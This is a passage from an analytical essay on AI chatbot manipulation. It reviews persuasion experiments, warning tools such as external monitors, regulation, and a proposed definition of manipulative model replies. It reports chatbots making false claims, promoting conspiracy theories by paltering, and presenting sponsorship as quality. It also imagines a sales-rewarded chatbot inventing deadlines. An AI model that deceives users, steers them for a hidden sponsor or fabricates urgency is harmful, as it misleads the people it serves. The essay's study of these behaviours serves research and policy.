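Disclosing incentives seems valuable, given Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results, but a tool that only reads the conversation often can't detect them. The company that runs the chatbot would have to declare them, and it might lie. AI Watchdog worked without this information, so it is the better evidence that warnings about techniques can work by themselves. The standardised effects, about 0.95 for AI Watchdog and 0.50 for DISARM, can't be compared fairly, because one trial measured choices and the other beliefs, and small trials that find a significant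 effect tend to exaggerate it.

It seems wise to keep the warnings outside the chatbot's control. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that some chatbots presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of its quality. A separate monitor avoids this problem, but it reads every private message and could itself steer people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want such monitors to run on the user's device and undergo independent audits.

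### The missing trial

None of these trials included an honest chatbot. A trial that did could compare four conditions:

1. no warning;
2. an origin label, which tells people only that they are talking to an AI;
3. a technique warning, which highlights a phrase and names the technique without mentioning anyone's aims;
4. an incentive disclosure, which tells people whom the chatbot works for and what it has instructions to recommend.

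Half of the people in each condition would talk to a manipulative chatbot and half to an honest one, making eight groups. The same alarm company could run both chatbots and instruct each to recommend a particular alarm. The honest one would recommend the alarm that suits the customer's home and give accurate reasons, including any real deadline. The manipulative one would push a worse alarm with false urgency and guilt. The origin label and the incentive disclosure would then be equally true of both chatbots, and only the technique warning should distinguish them.

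The technique warnings would have to be wrong sometimes. If they were based on the chatbot's plan, as in DISARM, the honest chatbot would never trigger one, and the trial couldn't measure how false alarms affect people's response to good advice. The researchers could use a detector that reads only the conversation, or add false alarms at a fixed rate.

Suppose that, without a warning, each chatbot makes people 15 points more willing to buy the alarm it recommends. The table shows two invented results of adding a warning.

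| | Increase with the manipulative chatbot | Increase with the honest chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 15 points | 15 points |
| Warning that helps people recognise manipulation | 3 points | 15 points |
| Warning that makes people distrust the chatbot | 3 points | 3 points |

A trial with only the manipulative chatbot would find a 12-point benefit in both cases. Including the honest chatbot lets researchers subtract the warning's effect on good advice from its effect on bad advice. The difference is 12 points if the warning helps people recognize manipulation and zero if it only makes them distrustful.

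Shen and colleagues have already built much of what such a trial needs. Their study of 1,035 people included chatbots with no hidden aim and others that used manipulative techniques to benefit the user, for example by encouraging healthier habits. Adding a chatbot that manipulates users for their own benefit would help show whether people object to the techniques or to the purpose behind them. The trial should also let people leave at any time and record when they do.

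The number of people needed in each group, for the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly:

*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *SD*² ÷ *D*²

*SD* is the standard deviation of the change in people's answers, which was about 24 points in the DISARM trial. *D* is the warning's effect on bad advice minus its effect on good advice. If *D* is 12 points, each group needs about 125 people, or 1,000 in total. A real warning would probably reduce the effect of both kinds of advice, perhaps by 12 points for bad advice and 6 for good. Detecting that 6-point difference would take about 500 people per group, or 4,000 in total, which is about 1.5 times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues recruited.

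## What a list of techniques misses and when origin matters

A warning about a persuasion technique has to identify a recognisable sign of it, such as the words "only two places left". Someone who has learned to recognise guilt appeals and false urgency would find few of either in some of the most persuasive chatbots, which change people's minds mainly by supplying a great many facts, some of them false. Another AI tool has shifted people's opinions just by suggesting how to finish their sentences. Anyone who judges persuasion by its techniques has to explain how to handle these cases.

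### Persuasion by quantity of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers randomly varied the persuasion strategy in the model's instructions. The strategies included storytelling, moral reframing (tying an issue to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening).

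Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than that 8.3-point baseline. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

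Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81% were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was right in 62% of its claims when told to use information and in 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a conversation combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would contain 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive combination would therefore produce six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, and about 15 accurate claims instead of five.

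The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model told to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

Hause Lin and colleagues found much the same with voters in a 2025 *Nature* study. Their chatbots argued for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about 10 points. The model became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts.

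Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Lin's team looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and found that emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive than facts. Although the chatbots had instructions to stay factual, those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

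An origin label wouldn't have helped these voters, because they all knew they were talking to an AI. They also knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A list of emotional tricks wouldn't have helped much either.

It isn't obvious that they needed help. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, sees the two studies as good news because they show people don't simply reject evidence against their side. The philosopher Adina Roskies is also encouraged, but points out that apparent facts sway people whether or not those facts are accurate.

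### Arguing for a false conclusion with true facts

The worry is greater when the conclusion is wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false.

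| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, with permission to invent evidence | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with orders to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

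When allowed to lie, the chatbot promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, and people rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted them. Telling it to be accurate cut the rise in belief in the theories it promoted by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. The three versions ran in separate experiments with separately recruited people, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing groups within a single trial, but the drop is large.

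Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions. In about 15% of conversations, it didn't really argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard version's effect while making few outright false claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot arguing that a government staged an attack can describe real occasions on which governments lied and leave out the evidence about the attack itself.

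Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, after people had heard the case for a theory, a second chatbot rebutted the false claims, and their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. However, the second chatbot had the full transcript and the first one's secret instructions, which a friend or a fact-checker would not have.

A developer can also build the restraint into the model. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was instructed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

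### What a checker would need to know

One-sided evidence is a technique that can't be spotted by checking each sentence on its own. Suppose the alarm company's chatbot tells a customer that burglaries in her area rose by 40% last year. They did, from five to seven, but the chatbot doesn't mention that burglaries fell in the rest of the town, or that in six of the seven cases the burglar walked in through an unlocked door. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, and a customer who locks her door may still buy an alarm she hardly needs.

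To catch this kind of omission, a checker has to know what the chatbot left out, which won't be in the transcript, and then decide whether the missing facts would have changed a sensible customer's mind. That is manageable for burglar alarms, and European consumer law already forbids traders to leave out material information that the average buyer needs. Deciding which omissions matter is much harder for immigration or tax policy, because experts disagree about which facts are important, and a regulator who ruled on them would soon be accused of taking sides.

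The listener's expectations also matter. Few people think a campaign leaflet is unfair because it leaves out the other party's best arguments, but the same selection of facts is misleading from an adviser that presents itself as neutral. So whether one-sidedness counts as manipulation depends partly on whether the listener knows whom the speaker represents, and a rule about techniques can't settle that from the words alone.

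Checking the individual claims takes a long time. In newer experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. At two minutes a claim, checking them all would take a listener more than an hour. Listeners couldn't rely on instinct instead, because the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

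Software can do some of this work, as it did for the researchers, and could at least flag false claims. For the rest, the most useful evidence is probably the chatbot's instructions. An investigator who can read them can easily recognise an order to promote one alarm and pack in as many supporting facts as possible. Salvi and colleagues similarly say that shopping chatbots are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

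### Influence through a writing tool

Autocomplete is a harder case because there is no persuasive message to check. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested a biased writing assistant on 2,582 people in experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the work. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided, another saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing and could accept them by pressing Tab, and a third read the AI's arguments as a list before they began.

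People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift. Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions. They selected themselves and may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that seeing the suggestions can be enough to change opinions.

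The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. People who used the assistant moved towards its position and the control group didn't. Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

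An earlier experiment with over 1,500 people had a similar result. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that users of a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it.

The tool's bias lies in the pattern of its suggestions, which offer phrases on one side and never on the other. A single suggestion, such as "tests give every pupil the same chance", is an ordinary opinion. It isn't false, urgent or flattering, and it arrives as help with the user's own essay, so she has no obvious reason to think about anyone's motives. She may then infer her opinion from what she has written, adjust her opinion to match it, or have the tool's arguments freshest in her mind. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

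Neither approach does well here. The users knew they had an AI assistant, and warning them about its bias changed nothing. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better, which is closer to what DISARM does in a chat. Testing the tool before people use it is more dependable. A tester can start thousands of essays on both sides of a question and count which side the suggestions favour. This still means judging how the tool works, but by its overall behaviour rather than by any one message.

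### What origin adds

The arguments for caring about origin are strongest when an individual message looks harmless. Several of these arguments depend on something other than origin, usually who the principal is.

A list of techniques misses volume. AI platforms now train bots to sound like political candidates and text with thousands of voters at once, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). Each voter sees only one conversation, so no voter can judge the scale. Machine origin explains how a campaign can hold so many conversations, but a regulator worried about scale needs to know how many took place and on whose behalf. A rule about origin can miss this entirely. Alabama Public Radio (2020) reported that American law let campaigns text individual voters as long as a person pressed "send". A campaign with enough volunteers could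 follow that rule and still send an enormous number of texts.

Writing tools can also create volume, because millions of separate users can work with the same biased model. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that such a model could sway a whole population. In this case it helps to know which model people are using, and a notice that reads only "AI" doesn't identify it.

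**Coordination.** When one operator runs a thousand accounts, readers don't know that the accounts are under common control. That is a fact about the principal, and whether a machine wrote the posts doesn't matter, as cyborg propaganda shows.

**Personalisation.** Before language models, someone had to profile each person and write the tailored message, which limited how far campaigns could go. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) describes this limit and suggests that models may remove it. So far the gain in persuasion looks small, as with the 0.43 points above. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages tailored by a model were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

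Data collection is a better reason for concern. Javaid reports that the campaign bots learn what each voter wants and that campaigns use this to shape later messages. A voter who mentions that she is behind on her rent might want to know where that information goes. The relevant facts are whom the bot is acting for and the hidden incentive, and they would matter just as much if a human volunteer had asked the questions.

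Most experiments pair strangers for a few minutes, so they don't capture the effects of long relationships. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people can be unusually persuasive with those who already know and trust them, and that nobody has established whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI accumulate. If a companion chatbot talks to someone every evening for a year and then recommends a product, she most needs to know about the hidden incentive. But she also has an interest in knowing that her companion is a machine, even if it never sells her anything, because she may be giving it time and affection that she would have given to a person.

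A chatbot can't pay a fine, so responsibility has to fall on the business that uses it, as British consumer guidance already provides, or on the company that built it. Liability therefore usually depends on who the principal is. Machine origin matters when the principal didn't ask for the misconduct. The voter chatbots, for example, were told to be factual but made false claims. To find out why, an investigator needs to know that a model produced the claims, which model it was, and what its instructions were. A record kept for investigators would provide this information better than a public label.

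Developers also have influence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a company whose models are the best persuaders can decide which positions those models will argue for. If both campaigns in an election rent the same model, naming the campaigns doesn't identify the developer, which could favor one side.

**The right to know** is the one argument that rests on machine origin itself. A voter who believes a candidate spent ten minutes answering her questions, when an AI did, holds a false belief even if everything it said about policy was accurate. She may have kept replying out of courtesy. Knowing the truth might not make her any harder to persuade. Waldron mentions a study in which an AI's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought a human expert was making them. But the voter's right to know doesn't depend on whether knowing would change her response, just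 as a patient's right to know who is operating doesn't depend on whether it changes the result.

### The call-centre objection

A sceptic can reply that none of this is new. A large call centre works from scripts, keeps records on customers, rings the same people for months and answers to one principal. If these features are objectionable, they were objectionable before chatbots existed, and a rule that applies only to machines would still allow them in call centres.

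Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing this in 2026. In 18,978 text conversations, they compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations in their career. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

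The AI's main advantage was speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then did no better than coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across the first two experiments, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no significant difference after the researchers adjusted for the number of claims.

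This supports the sceptic up to a point, since what the persuader did seems to matter more than whether it was a human or an AI. A human team might narrow the gap with a library of prepared answers, which the experiment prevented by disabling copy and paste. But no call centre can write a fresh, relevant 300-word reply to every customer in a second. Staff also cost money, and they can report a script to a newspaper or refuse to read it out. Some models refuse too, as GPT-5.2 did, but only if the developer has trained them to.

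When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Machine origin is a reasonable sign that a campaign's sponsor may be operating at great speed and low cost, so it makes sense for a regulator to look harder at such campaigns. But the limits can apply to everyone. For example, a rule could require any campaign that holds more than 100,000 private conversations to keep records and name its sponsor, whether people or machines write the messages.

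### Which rule for which harm

The three kinds of fact call for different measures.

| Harm | What someone needs to find out | Suitable measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False urgency, invented evidence, unfounded guilt | Whether the claim is true and the pressure justified | Technique rule for humans and machines alike |
| True but one-sided facts from a supposedly neutral adviser | What is missing, and whose interests the adviser serves | Rule against misleading omissions, together with disclosure of the principal |
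| Steering towards a sponsor's product or cause | Who is paying, and what the instructions say | Disclosure of the principal and its aim, with access to instructions for investigators |
| Many accounts posing as independent people | Whether one operator controls them | Disclosure of the principal, and checks for coordination by platforms |
| One-sided suggestions in a writing tool | The pattern over thousands of suggestions | Tests of the tool before and after release |
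| Mistaking a machine for a person | Whether a machine is replying | Disclosure of machine origin |

Disclosing the principal has a drawback that technique rules mostly avoid, because people discount a distrusted source even when it is right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. This reduced the correction's effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). These participants also wrote and argued more. Their suspicion left them less accurate, because ChatGPT was defending the view that most academic economists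 hold.

A disclosure should therefore be specific enough to act on. A customer who reads "This assistant earns more if you choose the Model 3" has a reason to ask about the other models. If the disclosure only says "this assistant may be biased", she has reason to doubt everything the assistant tells her, including true warnings such as that her back door doesn't lock.

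## How to define manipulative behaviour in a model

A regulator who wants to fine a company for manipulative replies, or a tester who wants to count them, needs a definition that usually leads two people to the same judgement about the same chat. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, but they disagree about ordinary cases, such as a parent's guilt trip. Some of these definitions also depend on what the speaker intends, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything.

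### Hidden, misleading or careless

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion and coercion are open, so the target can take them into account. A manipulator keeps the target from noticing or understanding the influence. The paper gives the example of a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of her are tempting her, but the decision is still hers. If other friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she stays sober as a result, they have manipulated her, even though she made the better choice.

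A message can count as open even if people don't understand all its psychological effects. Smokers can guess why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings and roughly how the warnings work. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put them there, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, the influence would be hidden, because it would violate an assumption that people can normally rely on.

The main objection is that some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues reply that the father coerced her if she couldn't resist an open guilt trip, and that otherwise she simply acted on a bad reason.

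That answer is consistent, but it makes the verdict depend on how the target responds. Klenk objects that a car salesman's behaviour shouldn't stop being manipulative just because the buyer sees through it. He also worries that governments would then prefer educating the public to restraining the manipulators. Susser and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Because it is often hard to tell whether an attempt worked, they focus on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This suits a tester, who has to judge a model's replies before anyone has been misled.

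Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation by the state the manipulator tries to put the target in. Ideally, our beliefs are true and we attend to the ones that matter for the decision, our desires match what we think we have most reason to do, and our emotions suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move her away from these ideals. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job. The risk is real but irrelevant to the decision, and Jack mentions it because he hopes anxiety will make her easier to bully.

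Noggle defines manipulation by the manipulator's own view of what the target should believe, want or feel. A critic, Gillian Brock, raised the case of an advertiser who works on people's feelings but sincerely believes in the message. Noggle accepts that this advertiser isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. The advertising may still be wrong for other reasons. Noggle's test is a reasonable way to judge a person's character, but it is less helpful for protecting the public, because a customer who buys an alarm out of exaggerated fear is no better off if the seller shares the fear.

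Noggle also argues against defining manipulation by a list of techniques, because the same technique can be fair or unfair. A vivid description of starving children can exploit someone's feelings, or it can help them give the children's suffering the weight it deserves. A bare list does have this problem, but a definition for models can attach conditions to each entry, as consumer law does.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, but doesn't care whether the chosen method shows the person any reasons for it. The manipulator doesn't have to hide anything or want the person to be wrong. Under this definition, a meditation app is manipulative if it sends reminders only to increase use of the app, rather than to show users why a break would do them good.

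This definition covers much ordinary selling, as well as parents who get young children to behave without explaining why. Klenk replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, so a broad definition isn't unfair to anyone. But a tester who adopted the definition would need another test to separate harmful carelessness from the harmless kind.

How to define manipulation remains an open question. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an issue for September 2026 in which Noggle debates Shlomo Cohen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture manipulation.

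### Does a model need an intention?

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone meant to hide it, and Noggle requires an intention to lead the target astray. Klenk requires only that someone aim to influence a person without concern for her reasons.

Suppose the alarm company trains its chatbot by rewarding completed sales, and the chatbot starts inventing deadlines. The company didn't want this, and nobody can say with confidence that the model intended to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. Some philosophers would say the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. Others might drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or blame designers who took too little care to prevent it.

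Klenk's account fits the alarm chatbot best, because the reward for a sale is the same whether the deadline is real or invented. But Klenk also suggested that machines may be unable to aim at showing people reasons, since most couldn't grasp even cause and effect. If so, any attempt by a machine to influence people would be manipulative, and his definition would become a test of origin. He was writing before today's chatbots, which can show customers detailed reasons for and against buying an alarm, however much or little they understand.

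Intention is hard to establish even in people. Noggle points out that to decide whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, we would have to know how much anger Smith thought was justified, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that society should encourage people to examine their own consciences, because outsiders can rarely be sure enough to punish anyone. Regulators can't rely on a chatbot to do the same. Investigators can read its instructions, but the alarm chatbot's instructions might not mention deadlines. It therefore seems better to define manipulative behaviour without referring to intention, and to consider intention when deciding who is to blame.

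### Judging the process

The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues doesn't require an intention. They call a model's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour;
- it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
- it is likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

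Rational persuasion meets only the first condition, provided the listener can follow the reasoning. If the alarm chatbot overwhelmed a customer with technical terms she couldn't understand, El-Sayed and colleagues would treat this as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

El-Sayed and colleagues aim their remedies at process harm because outcomes are hard to foresee. Advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. People also agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are harmful. Reducing manipulation should prevent some bad outcomes as well, since people make worse choices when something interferes with their reasoning. They intend this approach to complement the usual policies against harmful content, such as encouragement of self-harm.

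To find out what a developer could change, they sort the ways a model can influence people into six mechanisms:

- building trust and rapport;
- seeming human;
- personalising messages;
- deceiving people or lacking transparency;
- using manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering or gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement);
- altering how a choice appears, for example by cherry-picking facts.

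They list model features that contribute to each mechanism. A developer can train a model to flatter less or build a classifier that flags fearmongering, even though it can't control what a customer does after a chat.

Not all of these features are objectionable. They include politeness, and El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation, which can make good advice more relevant. A tester who counted every feature could give a polite, honest assistant a worse score than a blunt one that lies.

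A definition that includes the phrase "exploiting cognitive biases" also has to say which uses of a bias are unfair, because some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who must mention either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate first, although the wording may affect the patient's choice. That doesn't entitle the surgeon to pick whichever wording steers the patient, just as the inevitable bumping on a crowded train doesn't entitle a passenger to push a rival for a job out of the door. The surgeon can fairly give both figures.

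### What current rules count as manipulation

The AI Act's ban on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It covers only AI systems. The technique must distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

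The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the phrase "aim or effect" suggests that an effect is enough. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques during training without anyone designing them. They also make clear that the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion.

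The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices uses almost the same test of distortion. A practice meets the test if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so leads to a purchase or similar decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made. But the directive applies to any trader, whether they use a chatbot, a salesperson or a poster, and it doesn't require significant harm. For the practices in its annex, such as false deadlines, an authority doesn't have to prove distortion.

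The directive covers only dealings between traders and consumers. If a chatbot with nothing to sell used invented evidence to talk someone out of cancer treatment, the AI Act would be the more likely remedy.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is separate from the code on marking AI-generated content, is a voluntary 2025 code for developers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The chapter is about strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so a false deadline given to one customer would hardly count.

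The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets a high threshold. A model reaches it if it is capable of systematically and substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm can reasonably be expected as a result. Because the threshold concerns capability, a model could reach it without ever manipulating anyone in ordinary use.

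OpenAI and Anthropic have also published rules for how their models should behave in conversation. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec instructs the assistant not to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and gives psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples of steering. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude limits the model to legitimate means of changing people's minds, such as evidence and sound argument. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest if they are accurate and relevant, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

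Anthropic's rule is the closest of these to what a tester needs, because it separates fair from unfair uses of the same technique. A judge still has to decide what makes an emotional appeal accurate and relevant.

### Building a definition

A judge should assess each reply in the context of the conversation before it, because a harmless-looking question can set up a later appeal to fear. If a reply contains both good evidence and an unfair guilt appeal, the judge should record them separately. Some bias appears only across many conversations, as with the one-sided writing assistant, so a tester should also compare large numbers of replies.

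A list of techniques then tells judges where to look. It might include urgency, scarcity, guilt, fear, flattery, false choices, social pressure, claims of authority or human feeling, and selective use of facts. Finding one of these doesn't settle anything yet. The use of a technique is unfair if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- **Falsehood.** It relies on a claim that the writer had no good basis for making. "Only two places left" fails if the chatbot made up the number, even if the number happens to be right.
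- **Irrelevance.** It relies on something that has no bearing on the decision, as when Jack brings up Jill's job. A compliment on a customer's garden is no reason to buy an alarm.
- **Disproportion.** It produces more emotion or pressure than the facts justify. A small rise in burglaries may justify some concern, but not a description of a family tied up in the cellar. Asking a fifth time after four refusals, with no new reason, is also disproportionate.
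- **Concealment.** It hides something that the person could reasonably expect to know, such as who is paying for the advice or an important fact on the other side.

The tests for falsehood, irrelevance and disproportion follow Noggle's ideals for beliefs and emotions, except that the judge applies them using the evidence instead of the speaker's opinion of it. The test for concealment comes from the account of hidden influence. It depends on what a reasonable person could expect to know, so a trick still counts as concealment even if a particular customer happens to see through it.

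Under the falsehood condition, an honest mistake is not manipulation. If a chatbot repeats a wrong date from the company's booking system, the company should correct the error, but the model had a basis for the claim. If the company falsified the booking system, it is manipulating its customers through the chatbot. Investigators can use records to check whether the model had a basis for its claim and whether the company falsified the system, without deciding what the model believes.

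The aim of a reply doesn't affect whether it is manipulative. A health chatbot that invents a deadline to get a woman to book a cancer screening has still manipulated her, though a regulator might decide not to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a man who manipulates a friend to keep her from returning to an abusive partner. He may be justified on balance, but it would have been better to find another way. Evaluators should record the model's instructions and training rewards separately, to help establish who is responsible and whether anyone concealed a sponsor.

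The basic definition also needs no harm threshold. Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, and they use a lower threshold in their own tests. Researchers can't ethically inflict serious harm on participants, and small harms to many people can add up. A false deadline that costs a million customers €20 each takes €20 million in total, although no customer loses much. Harm should determine the response. A tester can record every manipulative reply, a consumer authority can act when such replies affect purchases, and the heaviest penalties can apply only when the harm is significant.

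The same standard should apply to human and machine text. If judges change their verdict on a reply when its byline changes, they are probably reacting to its origin. Claims about the speaker are an exception. "As a father of two, I wouldn't wait" may be true when a salesman writes it, but a chatbot has no basis for it, so it meets the falsehood condition. This definition is compatible with the duty under Article 50 to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

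A reply is manipulative if it uses a listed technique to influence what someone believes, feels or does, and the technique relies on falsehood, irrelevance, disproportion or concealment.

### Five test cases

The table applies this definition and the three philosophical accounts to five cases. The "writer" can be a person or a model.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Careless influence | Stepwise definition |
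| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot tells a customer that a council grant for alarms ends at midnight, and it does | No | No | Depends on why the writer mentioned it | No |
| A chatbot invents the same deadline | Yes | Yes, if the writer meant to mislead | Yes | Yes: falsehood |
| A smoker who is thinking of quitting gets a vivid, accurate description of lung cancer | No | No, if the writer thinks the fear is justified | Depends on why the writer chose it | No |
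| A chatbot recommends an alarm using only true facts, selected for a sponsor it doesn't mention | Yes | Yes, if the writer meant to leave out relevant facts | Yes, if the writer cared only about the sale | Yes: concealment |
| A user asks for extravagant praise before a job interview | No | No, if nobody expects her to take it literally | Probably yes | No |

The stepwise definition gives the same answers as hidden influence in all five cases, but the two differ on the father's guilt trip, which is open and may well be disproportionate. Applying the other two accounts often requires knowing what the writer was thinking, which would leave several cells of the table undecided for a model.

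Whether a frightening message about smoking is manipulative depends on whether the fear is in proportion to the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic images of the dangers of smoking as an influence that doesn't seem manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. A warning would become manipulative if it suggested that one cigarette at a party was likely to kill the reader. Judges will sometimes disagree about how much fear is too much. They can narrow the disagreement by writing down the size of the risk before they read the message, then asking whether the message leaves a reader with roughly the right idea of that risk.

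Hidden sponsorship is the hardest case to catch, and a judge who sees only the transcript should probably record "can't tell" instead of "not manipulative". If the chatbot clearly names its sponsor, the customer can expect some advocacy. But if it promises a full comparison of alarms and leaves out the best competitor, it is still concealing something.

A user who asks for praise has agreed only to the praise she asked for. If she then wants to know whether her interview answers are good enough, and the chatbot calls weak answers brilliant, it is giving her an unfounded assessment that she may rely on. If the chatbot uses her good mood to sell her a €200 interview course, the praise has become a sales technique that has no bearing on whether the course is worth the money.

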